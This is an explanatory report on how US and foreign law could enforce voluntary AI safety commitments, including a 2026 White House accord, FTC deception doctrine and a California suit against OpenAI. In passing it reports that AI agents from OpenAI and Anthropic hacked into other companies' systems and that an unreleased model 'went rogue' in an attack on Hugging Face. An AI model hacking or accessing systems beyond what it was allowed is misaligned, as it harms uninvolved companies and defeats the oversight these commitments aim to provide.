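# How governments can enforce voluntary AI commitments when companies fail to meet them

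## What AI companies have promised governments

A voluntary AI commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will develop or release AI. Companies have made several sets of these commitments to governments since 2023. The three that matter most in the United States are eight promises made to the White House in July 2023, a set agreed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and an accord that six companies and President Donald Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. All three mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and none states a penalty for a company that breaks its promises. To act on a broken promise without passing a new law, a government has to use its existing powers. It can sue over misleading claims to consumers, set terms when it buys software, press for audits, and publish what it finds.

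How far those powers reach depends a good deal on what exactly the companies promised.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists all eight. Four deal with safety and security. The companies would "red-team" their models by having testers attack them to find flaws. They would share information about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it. They would also reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

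The other four commitments come under the heading of trust. The companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognize them, and to publish a report on each significant new model covering its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests they ran. They also promised to prioritize research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and the early detection of cancer. An outsider can see whether a company published a report on a new model, but it is much harder to say what would break a promise to help with climate change.

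Two limits in the text matter for enforcement. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than the industry frontier of July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a weaker system without being bound by them. The commitments also last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" take effect. Congress has passed no such law, but a company might argue that a state law, such as California's transparency statute for frontier developers, has ended the commitments.

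Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Researchers later scored the signatories on their compliance and found large differences between them.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories were a more international group than those of the American commitments. They included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as the large American developers and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies mainly promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February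 2025. In a safety framework, a company describes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

On paper, that last clause is the strongest in any of the three sets, but the Seoul commitments largely commit companies to making further commitments. Each company writes its own thresholds and can later change them, so anyone alleging a breach has to check the version of the company's framework that applied at the time. The companies also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks, but a company can meet this commitment by saying that they don't.

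### The accord of September 2026

The 2026 accord followed public admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump posted the one-page document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on Truth Social after a closed lunch at the White House, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists those who signed alongside the President: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Later White House statements name SpaceX as the signatory because xAI is now part of it. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023,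 are not among the six companies.

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during both training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
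2. **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended", and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside body assesses the same thing.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** The committee oversees the people who run the controls and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors.

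The design resembles financial oversight in a corporation, with controls, internal audit, outside auditors and an audit committee. But a financial auditor checks a listed company's accounts against accounting standards that the company did not write, while the AI auditor checks whether controls are operating as the company intended, a test that a weak control can easily pass. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before.

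Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on.

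The accord is also separate from a voluntary process for vetting models before release. The White House decided in August to keep the framework for that process private, according to Fortune (2026), so the public cannot tell what participating companies agree to.

### The task force and the December deadlines

The accord as signed had no dates and no overseer. Within a week, Trump announced a task force to oversee it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, which Trump had left off his list on the driveway, would head a "Super Intelligence Force". The name reflects the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

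*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the task force divided the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary. Michael is responsible for building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

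Its leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that was late, and according to the White House, the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

The commitments were given deadlines on 3 December 2026, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the schedule from a statement the White House posted on X that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The wording is weaker for the fourth layer, an independent board committee. The Jerusalem Post, in *Trump's AI task force sets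 deadline for external auditor*, quoted the statement as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord.

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but some commitments are still hard to verify. Anyone can check on New Year's Day whether a company has announced its roadmap. A company can hire an auditor without announcing it, however, so outsiders may have to take its word. The standards due in January are internal, and the companies set the minimum. A company that schedules a board review and then postpones it has still "aimed" to hold one. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet its deadline by signing an engagement letter on 31 December and receive the first audit report a year or more later.

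| | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026; deadlines added 3 December 2026 |
| Signatories | Seven companies at first; eight more in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Sixteen companies at first; four more later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), with the President |
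| Main duties | Red-team models, share risk information, protect weights, reward reports of flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish model reports, research societal risks, build AI for social problems | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, an independent board committee |
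| Deadline | None; in force until regulation on substantially the same issues | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Team, auditor and roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards, and a board review the companies "aim" to hold, by 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody named | The company, which explains what part outsiders play, if any | The internal team, an auditor the company hires, and the board committee; the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord |
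| Stated consequence of breach | None | None | None |

### Why a promise to the President is not law

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". That is legally compatible with Trump's description of it as "morally binding", although the two sound contradictory.

Under American law, a contract requires each side to give or promise something in return for what it gets, which lawyers call consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a court to apply, and the parties must not have signaled that they don't want the agreement to be legally enforceable. The accord looks weak on all three requirements. Its four steps fall on the companies, and none commits the government to anything in return. A word like "robust" gives a judge little to measure conduct against. The President's phrase probably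 helps the companies, because calling a promise morally binding and presenting it as voluntary suggests that nobody can sue on it.

Courts sometimes make an exception and enforce a promise without any exchange when someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result, a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The government would have to argue that it held off from something, most likely regulation, because it trusted the companies. That argument would be awkward for an administration that opposes regulation anyway. Even if the government won, it might not recover much. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to cover the loss, and the government's financial loss would be hard to calculate if, for example, a company hired its auditor three weeks late.

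A regulation, by contrast, binds a company whether or not the company agrees. But a federal agency can issue one only if Congress has given it the power, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and a statute then sets the fine or other sanction. Nobody went through those steps for the accord. Trump's signature does not make up for that, because even a formal executive order is mostly an instruction to federal agencies, and a president needs a statute or a constitutional power to bind a private company. The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

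"Voluntary" has a fairly narrow legal meaning. The company did not have to make the promise, and breaking it is not in itself unlawful. Other laws still apply, including laws about what the company tells people.

### Ways to fail

A company that promises to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 could break that promise, or avoid being bound by it, in at least six ways.

- **Not acting.** The company hires nobody and has no plan to.
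- **Acting late.** It hires an auditor in March.
- **Acting in part.** The auditor examines the cybersecurity controls and never sees the ones for biological threats.
- **Rewriting the promise.** The company announces that an advisory panel of its own choosing will now count as its external evaluator.
- **Withdrawing.** It declares that it no longer considers itself a party to the accord.
- **Falsely reporting compliance.** It tells the task force, or its customers, that an auditor has examined all its controls when no auditor has.

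A company breaches a commitment when it misses a deadline or does only part of what it promised. Critics accused several companies of this in 2024 and 2025, and the companies disputed it. A company that openly rewrites or withdraws a commitment before acting against it does not break it. For example, a company that raises the risk threshold in its safety framework a week before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one may not have breached anything, though many people would think worse of it than of a company that published a report a month late. Because the accord is a joint text, a single signatory would find it harder to rewrite quietly than its own framework, but could still withdraw from it.

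False reporting is legally different from breaking a promise because a report is a statement of fact. If a company says "We have hired an auditor" when it hasn't, laws against lying apply, even though it had no duty to hire one. "We will hire an auditor" is about the future, so it is neither true nor false when the company says it, unless the company never meant to do it and has therefore misrepresented its intentions.

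Different laws apply depending on whether a company misleads the government, the public or investors. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the executive branch about a matter within its jurisdiction. The speaker need not be under oath or hold a government contract. If a company misleads the public, Section 5 of the FTC Act applies. It forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. Securities law protects investors, which now matters for Anthropic because it has issued a prospectus for a public offering.

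The distinction between a broken promise and a false statement is not always clear. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in 2023 that a company that breaks a public commitment could face FTC action under Section 5 of the FTC Act, because the agency has treated some broken public promises as unfair or deceptive. On that theory, the promise is also a claim to customers about how the company behaves. An FTC inquiry is one of the first tests of whether the theory works for AI safety.

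Companies risk liability for false reporting mostly when they report, which gives them an incentive to disclose little. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board. Zuckerberg described it that way on the day, with auditors checking the procedures and reporting back to boards. A company that does little and says little outside the boardroom gives a prosecutor or the FTC less to work with than one that publishes a detailed account and gets part of it wrong. Silence is safer, though not completely safe, since an omission can also deceive. The reporting system that Michael is building could change this if companies use it, because every notice they file would be a statement to the government.

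### Four views on enforcement

People who want these promises enforced disagree about how to do it. Some favor consumer-protection law, arguing that a public safety promise is a claim to customers, so the FTC and state attorneys general can sue a company whose conduct does not match it. Others want agencies that buy AI to write the promises into their contracts, require signed certifications of compliance, and stop dealing with companies that break them. A third group favors independent audits and public reporting, and expects customers, investors and the press to punish the failures these document. Still others, including Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, think none of this works without legislation. Pascal told reporters after the signing that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between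 developers.

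## The case for using consumer-protection law

The argument that the FTC can enforce AI commitments is about as old as the commitments. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye on the White House commitments of July 2023, stresses how publicly the companies made them. Senior officials affirmed them in person at the White House, and at least some of the companies then repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can enforce a promise to consumers whether it appears in a privacy policy, terms of service or a blog post, even if the company made it voluntarily.

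The firm conceded that many of the commitments were vague or concerned the future. But it thought a few were specific enough to enforce immediately, such as promises to test models for listed risks and to tell users what the systems can and can't do. It also pointed out that states have nearly identical consumer laws, so a state attorney general could bring a similar case if the FTC did not.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also told a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026 that the country should look to existing laws before seeking new ones, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan, who works for a professional association of privacy specialists, summarized Ferguson's position as being that new powers might be worth considering once product-liability and consumer-protection laws prove insufficient. Zweifel-Keegan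 concluded that the FTC can enforce the 2026 accord. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, called for enforcing existing laws against AI companies in the same month as Ferguson's remarks, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

Khan and Ferguson disagree about much else, including the order that Khan's FTC obtained in 2024 against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could generate fake product reviews. Ferguson dissented, and the agency set the order aside in December 2025. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the FTC faulted the original complaint because it did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive material, or had reason to know that its users would. The agency has since cut back on cases over what AI tools can do, but it still brings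 cases over false claims companies make about them. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson told senators in April that the FTC would pursue deceptive AI claims but should not be an overarching regulator of the technology.

Consumer-protection law suits broken safety promises better than most complaints about AI, because the company chose the standard. The FTC only has to decide what the company led people to believe and whether it was true, not how often a frontier model needs an audit.

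### What counts as deception

Section 5 doesn't define a deceptive practice. The working definition, which has three elements, comes from a letter the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee, summarizing decades of its own decisions and court rulings.

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer. The claim can be express or implied. The FTC judges the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not rescue a misleading headline.
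2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it normally treats claims about health or safety the same way. A company can offer evidence to rebut the presumption.

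The FTC does not have to prove that a company's claim injured anyone, as Fair (2019) noted in an outline of FTC law. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, which makes deception much easier to establish than fraud.

The presumption about safety could matter a good deal, because without it a company might argue that hardly anyone picks a chatbot for its audit arrangements. But the presumption comes from cases about products that could hurt the buyer, including one about Firestone tires. Much of the 2026 accord deals with harm to other people, such as an attack on a company that never bought the model. Some customers surely care about that, but the FTC might need a survey or testimony to show that it affects their choices.

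Obvious exaggeration, or "puffery", and honestly held opinions generally fall outside the rule. An AI company can probably call itself the most thoughtful in the industry without legal risk.

Companies also need evidence before they make an objective claim. Consumers assume that an advertiser has some basis for a factual statement, so making one without any basis misleads them, even if the statement turns out to be right. The FTC can therefore ask what tests a company had run when it said its safety controls worked, and doesn't have to show that the controls failed. It used this approach against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to DiResta, Workado advertised the tool as accurate on a broad range of writing, but the underlying model was trained or tuned mainly to classify academic work. The final order bars Workado from making unsupported claims.

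The accord's promise that models won't hack outside systems "in unintended ways" shows how this might work for AI safety. If a signatory advertised that its controls prevent such hacking, it would need to have test results supporting the claim when it made it.

### Unfairness, which needs no false statement

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and a practice can be unfair even if the company has made no statements. The test again has three parts, which ICLE, a research center that takes an economic approach to regulation, set out in comments to the FTC in 2026. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

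The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security, so it could plausibly use it against an AI developer whose weak controls exposed customers' files. For most broken commitments, though, the injury would be hard to show. Failing to hire an auditor, for example, doesn't hurt a customer directly, so the FTC would have to link the missing audit to a harm that had happened or was likely, such as a leak that a competent auditor could be expected to prevent. Ferguson might be especially reluctant to apply the test loosely, since the Rytr dissent relied on the need to prove substantial and unavoidable injury.

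### From investigation to penalty

An FTC case against a company that has broken a promise would normally go through four stages.

1. The FTC sends a civil investigative demand, an order much like a subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. It does not need proof of a violation first. The company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Officials said in September 2026 that they planned to send formal demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and others.
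2. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. An administrative law judge inside the agency hears some cases. In others the FTC goes straight to a federal court and asks for an injunction.
3. The company usually settles by accepting a consent order, often without admitting the allegations. The FTC publishes an administrative settlement for comment before making it final. These orders commonly last 20 years, and they can require things that the law does not, such as regular outside assessments.
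4. If the company violates the order, the government can ask a court for civil penalties. Each violation counts separately, and so can each day that a violation continues.

A first violation usually brings no fine because Congress attached civil penalties to violations of FTC orders and specific FTC rules, but not to violations of the general ban in Section 5. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had already ruled the same practice unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. None of the FTC's rules or litigated rulings deals with AI safety promises.

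Until 2021 the FTC had another way to make a company pay in a first case against it. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts also used that section to order companies to repay customers or give up their profits. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not awards of money.

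The remaining route is slower. If no specific rule applies, the FTC has to win an administrative order, then sue in court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That would be hard to prove against a company that missed a deadline by a few weeks. Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill in April 2026 to restore the FTC's older power.

Recent AI cases may give a misleading impression of how much the FTC can collect. The proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC accused the company of deceiving small businesses about earnings and refunds when it sold them business opportunities, an area where specific rules let the FTC seek money. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement. DiResta reports that an American media company agreed to pay $880,000 over a supposedly AI-powered advertising service called "Active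 Listening", which according to the FTC did no listening. An AI developer accused of breaking a safety commitment could make a similar deal, but it would know that the FTC had little chance of winning money from it in court.

### Companies that broke voluntary codes

The closest precedents come from privacy law. Under the Safe Harbor program, which began in 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016. Companies joined either program voluntarily, by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that they followed its principles and saying so in their privacy policies. European courts eventually struck down both programs, but while the programs operated, the FTC brought what the law firm Kelley Drye calls "numerous" cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply.

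In most of those cases, a company had let its certification lapse, or had never finished applying, and still advertised its membership. FTC staff could check the claim against a government list. Cases about whether a member had followed the principles were rarer and took more work.

The first case was against Google. In 2011 the FTC alleged that the company had used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network, Buzz, without giving users the notice and choice that the Safe Harbor principles required. Google settled under a consent order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices or its compliance with any privacy program, including privately run ones. The order also required an outside assessment of Google's privacy program every two years for 20 years.

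The government brought a new case against Google within a year of the order becoming final. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep Google's advertising network from tracking them, but it placed tracking cookies on their computers anyway. The complaint also included a count about an industry code. Google had said that it followed the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association, which required members to disclose how they collected and used data. The government argued that this claim was also false because Google had misdescribed its cookies. In 2012 Google agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $22.5 million, a penalty the government could demand only because of the 2011 order.

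The Google cases show fairly clearly how a voluntary promise can become a legal duty, but they differ from the AI commitments in important ways. The FTC had told European officials in advance that it would enforce the Safe Harbor principles, and companies joined on that understanding. Companies also had to advertise that they had joined, so they had clearly made a public claim. The 2026 accord has neither feature. Kelley Drye acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to rule on the agency's theory.

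### A signatory with no auditor

Suppose that one of the six signatories has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the day after the White House deadline.

A deception case looks weak if the company has never mentioned the accord to its customers. The FTC could still treat the signed text, which the President published, as a public representation. Someone who read the news in September might reasonably have believed the company would hire an auditor. But the White House set the deadline later, so the company could say it never promised a date.

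The FTC would also have trouble showing that the commitment was material, meaning that it mattered to consumers. It presumes that express claims are material partly because businesses don't usually pay to promote things that nobody cares about. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that left the accord out of its marketing. The FTC could argue that the company deceived customers by failing to tell them about the missing auditor. In the 1983 letter, though, the FTC accepted that an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would benefit from the information. The company's words or conduct must have created a false expectation that the information would have corrected. An unfairness case would probably fail as well without a consumer injury.

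Now suppose the company's sales page for business customers reads "Independent auditors check our safety controls." This is an express claim about the present, it is false, and the company can't have had evidence for it. It concerns safety, and its audience includes corporate buyers who may have to justify their choice of supplier to their boards. The FTC could meet all three parts of the test with the web page and a civil investigative demand for the auditor's contract.

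Real companies may well do something in between. A company might sincerely promise in an October blog post to have an auditor by the end of the year, then leave the post on its site. A customer who reads it in January would reasonably think that an auditor exists. If the company knows there is no auditor and still leaves the post up, it is in a much worse position than a company that has said nothing.

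Even if the FTC won easily, the company might not have to hire an auditor. The usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, so the company with the misleading sales page could delete the sentence. To require more, the FTC would have to negotiate or win a broader order, as it did when it required outside assessments of Google's privacy program. If a signatory accepted a similar term, it would be legally required to hire an outside assessor and could face penalties if it didn't.

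### Promises to governments and promises about the future

A company's lawyers would probably object that it made its promise to the President, not to the consumers Section 5 protects. The privacy cases partly answer this objection. Safe Harbor companies also made their promises to a government department, and the FTC still sued when they misled the public about those promises. A Section 5 case depends on the impression consumers got, and an AI company that publicizes its signature is trying to make an impression. But in the Safe Harbor cases, the FTC could always point to the company's own privacy policy. It would have nothing comparable against a signatory that said nothing publicly about its commitment, so the objection seems right for that company.

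The lawyers could also say that a broken promise isn't a false statement unless the company never intended to keep it. The FTC has not always accepted this limit. In its 1983 letter, it listed failure to perform promised services among practices it had found misleading or deceptive. One case it cited involved Jay Norris, a company that guaranteed "immediate and prompt" delivery but didn't consistently provide it.

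The agency made a similar argument in 2000 against Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share customers' personal information and then tried to sell it after going out of business. The agency's case did not depend on whether Toysmart meant the promise when it made it.

However, customers of Jay Norris and Toysmart had handed over money or data under the promise in question, so it was practically part of the deal. A chatbot subscriber would find it harder to argue that an audit of the developer's biosecurity controls was part of the purchase. The FTC's case would be stronger if the developer had used those audits to sell a product to businesses.

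The rule on prior evidence might help with promises too. A company that names a date implies that it has a plan to meet it. If the FTC obtained the company's emails and found no budget for an auditor, no shortlist and no one assigned to the job, the agency could argue that the company had no reasonable basis for making the promise. This would extend a rule that the FTC developed mainly for claims about products, and a judge might reject that extension.

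### The dispute over implied promises

In July 2026, a dispute arose over how far the FTC can go in finding promises that a company never explicitly made. The agency asked for comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), which its two commissioners had both voted to publish. The proposal followed an executive order in which Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

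According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers. This message comes partly from advertising and partly from the basic idea that people use AI to solve problems and get information. A company that deliberately steers its model toward some other, undisclosed goal may therefore deceive its users. A model's ordinary mistakes generally don't count as deception. A company can protect itself by disclosing the goal prominently, but not by burying it in the terms of service.

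If this theory is right, it would help anyone trying to enforce a safety commitment. An agency that can infer a promise of objectivity from general chatbot marketing should find it easier to infer a promise of outside audits from a document a company signed. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) supports the broad premise that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer-protection issue, because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

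Critics object to the theory on several grounds. ICLE argues that a deception case needs a concrete and material claim, and finds few such claims in what the major developers publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warn users in their terms that answers may be wrong. xAI calls its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking", but ICLE thinks a court may well treat the phrase as puffery. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fault the FTC for citing no survey, study or complaint data on what consumers expect. They find this particularly odd because the same FTC document reminds companies that they must have evidence for their own claims. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), ZwillGen adds that the agency misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them.

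Some of the criticism wouldn't apply to safety commitments. ICLE and the advocacy groups rely heavily on the First Amendment because the FTC would have to judge the content of a chatbot's answers. But whether a company has hired an auditor is an ordinary fact about its business, and a false advertisement about it has little constitutional protection. Customers also learn nothing about audits from a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes. The complaint about missing evidence does apply, because the FTC can't assume that consumers know about the accord, let alone that they expect a particular company to comply with it.

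The critics accept a narrower kind of case. ICLE says that the FTC may investigate whether AI providers honor their "concrete representations", and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF acknowledge in their comments that the agency has authority over security representations and marketing claims. So the company with the false sales page would find little support among them, while a case against the silent company would depend on a theory of implied promises that they reject. Even if the statement were finalized, a judge would still have to decide what Section 5 means, because a policy statement normally has less force than any other kind of agency guidance, as BCLP, another law firm, points out.

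### Broken commitments in EU, British and Australian law

Lawmakers elsewhere have written rules for some of the problems that American lawyers have to argue about. In the European Union, Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers companies that fail to comply with a code of conduct. Breaking a commitment in the code is misleading if four conditions hold:

- The company has undertaken to follow the code.
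- The commitment is firm and verifiable, as opposed to aspirational.
- The company has told consumers, in its advertising or another commercial practice, that the code binds it.
- The breach is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

The directive defines a code broadly enough that the 2026 accord might qualify. A regulator would not have to prove that a signatory lied when it signed, because the later breach can make the practice misleading. The promise to hire an external auditor looks firm and verifiable, unlike a statement that a company "will aim" to hold a board review. But under the third condition, the article doesn't apply to a company that has never told European consumers it follows the accord, which is much the same result as under American law.

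EU lawmakers have since set stricter rules for environmental promises. Under amendments that took effect on 27 September 2026, a company can't advertise its future environmental performance without a detailed public plan that includes measurable, time-bound targets and regular checks by an independent expert. The amendments cover only environmental claims, but a similar rule for AI safety would bar a company from advertising a safety promise unless an independent auditor regularly checked it.

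In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced Britain's version of the EU rules. The new law still bans misleading actions that are likely to affect consumers' decisions. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority no longer has to go to court to establish a breach of consumer law. It can investigate a company, send it a provisional notice, hear its response, and then decide that the company broke the law and fine it. The company can appeal to a court, or it can offer undertakings, which the authority can also enforce with fines.

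The British authority can therefore fine a company for a first violation, whereas the FTC would usually have to get an order first and wait for the company to break it. The authority opened its first investigations under the new powers in November 2025, into the online prices and sales tactics of eight businesses. A case about an AI safety pledge would be much less familiar, and the authority would still need to show that the pledge was likely to influence consumers.

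Australian law is probably the most useful for enforcing promises about the future. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and the victim doesn't have to be a consumer. Under section 4, a statement about a future matter is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it. The company has to produce some evidence that it had such grounds, or the court will assume it had none. If a signatory had told Australian customers in October that it would hire an auditor by the end of the year, it would need evidence of more than good intentions, such as talks with audit firms or an approved budget.

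Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law carries no fine. To seek one, the regulator has to use other sections, which cover more specific kinds of false claim. But others can also sue under section 18, including a competitor that paid for an audit and lost business to a company that promised one but didn't carry it out.

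## The first tests: the FTC inquiry and California's suit against OpenAI

Two government actions that began in 2026 may show how far American consumer law applies to AI safety. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, and California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The FTC has said very little about its inquiry, but California's 31-page complaint allows outsiders to examine the state's legal theory in much more detail.

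At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those suits are about ChatGPT's conversations with users, including children and people who asked it for medical advice. California's suit is about how OpenAI tests unreleased models and what it told the public about those tests, which is much closer to the subject of the White House and Seoul commitments.

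### What the FTC has confirmed

An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, after the New York Post broke the story. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency opened the inquiry before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was apparently not the original reason for it.

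On 15 October a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency declined to say more. In this kind of investigation, an FTC subpoena is normally a civil investigative demand.

The contents of the demands are known only from press reports. According to CBS News, Axios reported that the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Documents about incidents could show what a company knew when it described its models as safe. Documents about safeguards could show whether it had evidence for its claims before making them, as the FTC requires. Of the three subjects, the agency is most familiar with privacy policies. None of these is a commitment to a government, but a broad request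 about safeguards could easily cover a company's files on such a commitment.

Capelouto and Gold also reported that the inquiry covered METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and that the agency was expected to send demands within weeks. The October confirmation covered only the two developers. METR doesn't sell a frontier model, so it would be an odd target for a case about misleading consumers, but it could be a useful witness. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant documents, and an evaluator may have its own record of how a model behaved and what the developer said about it. Such demands could make evaluators warier of writing things down, which would be a problem for the 2026 accord because it depends on outside evaluators.

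Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, which complicates the inquiry further. Reports to the task force might alert the FTC to a false public statement. But the task force wants cooperation from six companies and may not welcome a lawsuit against two of them.

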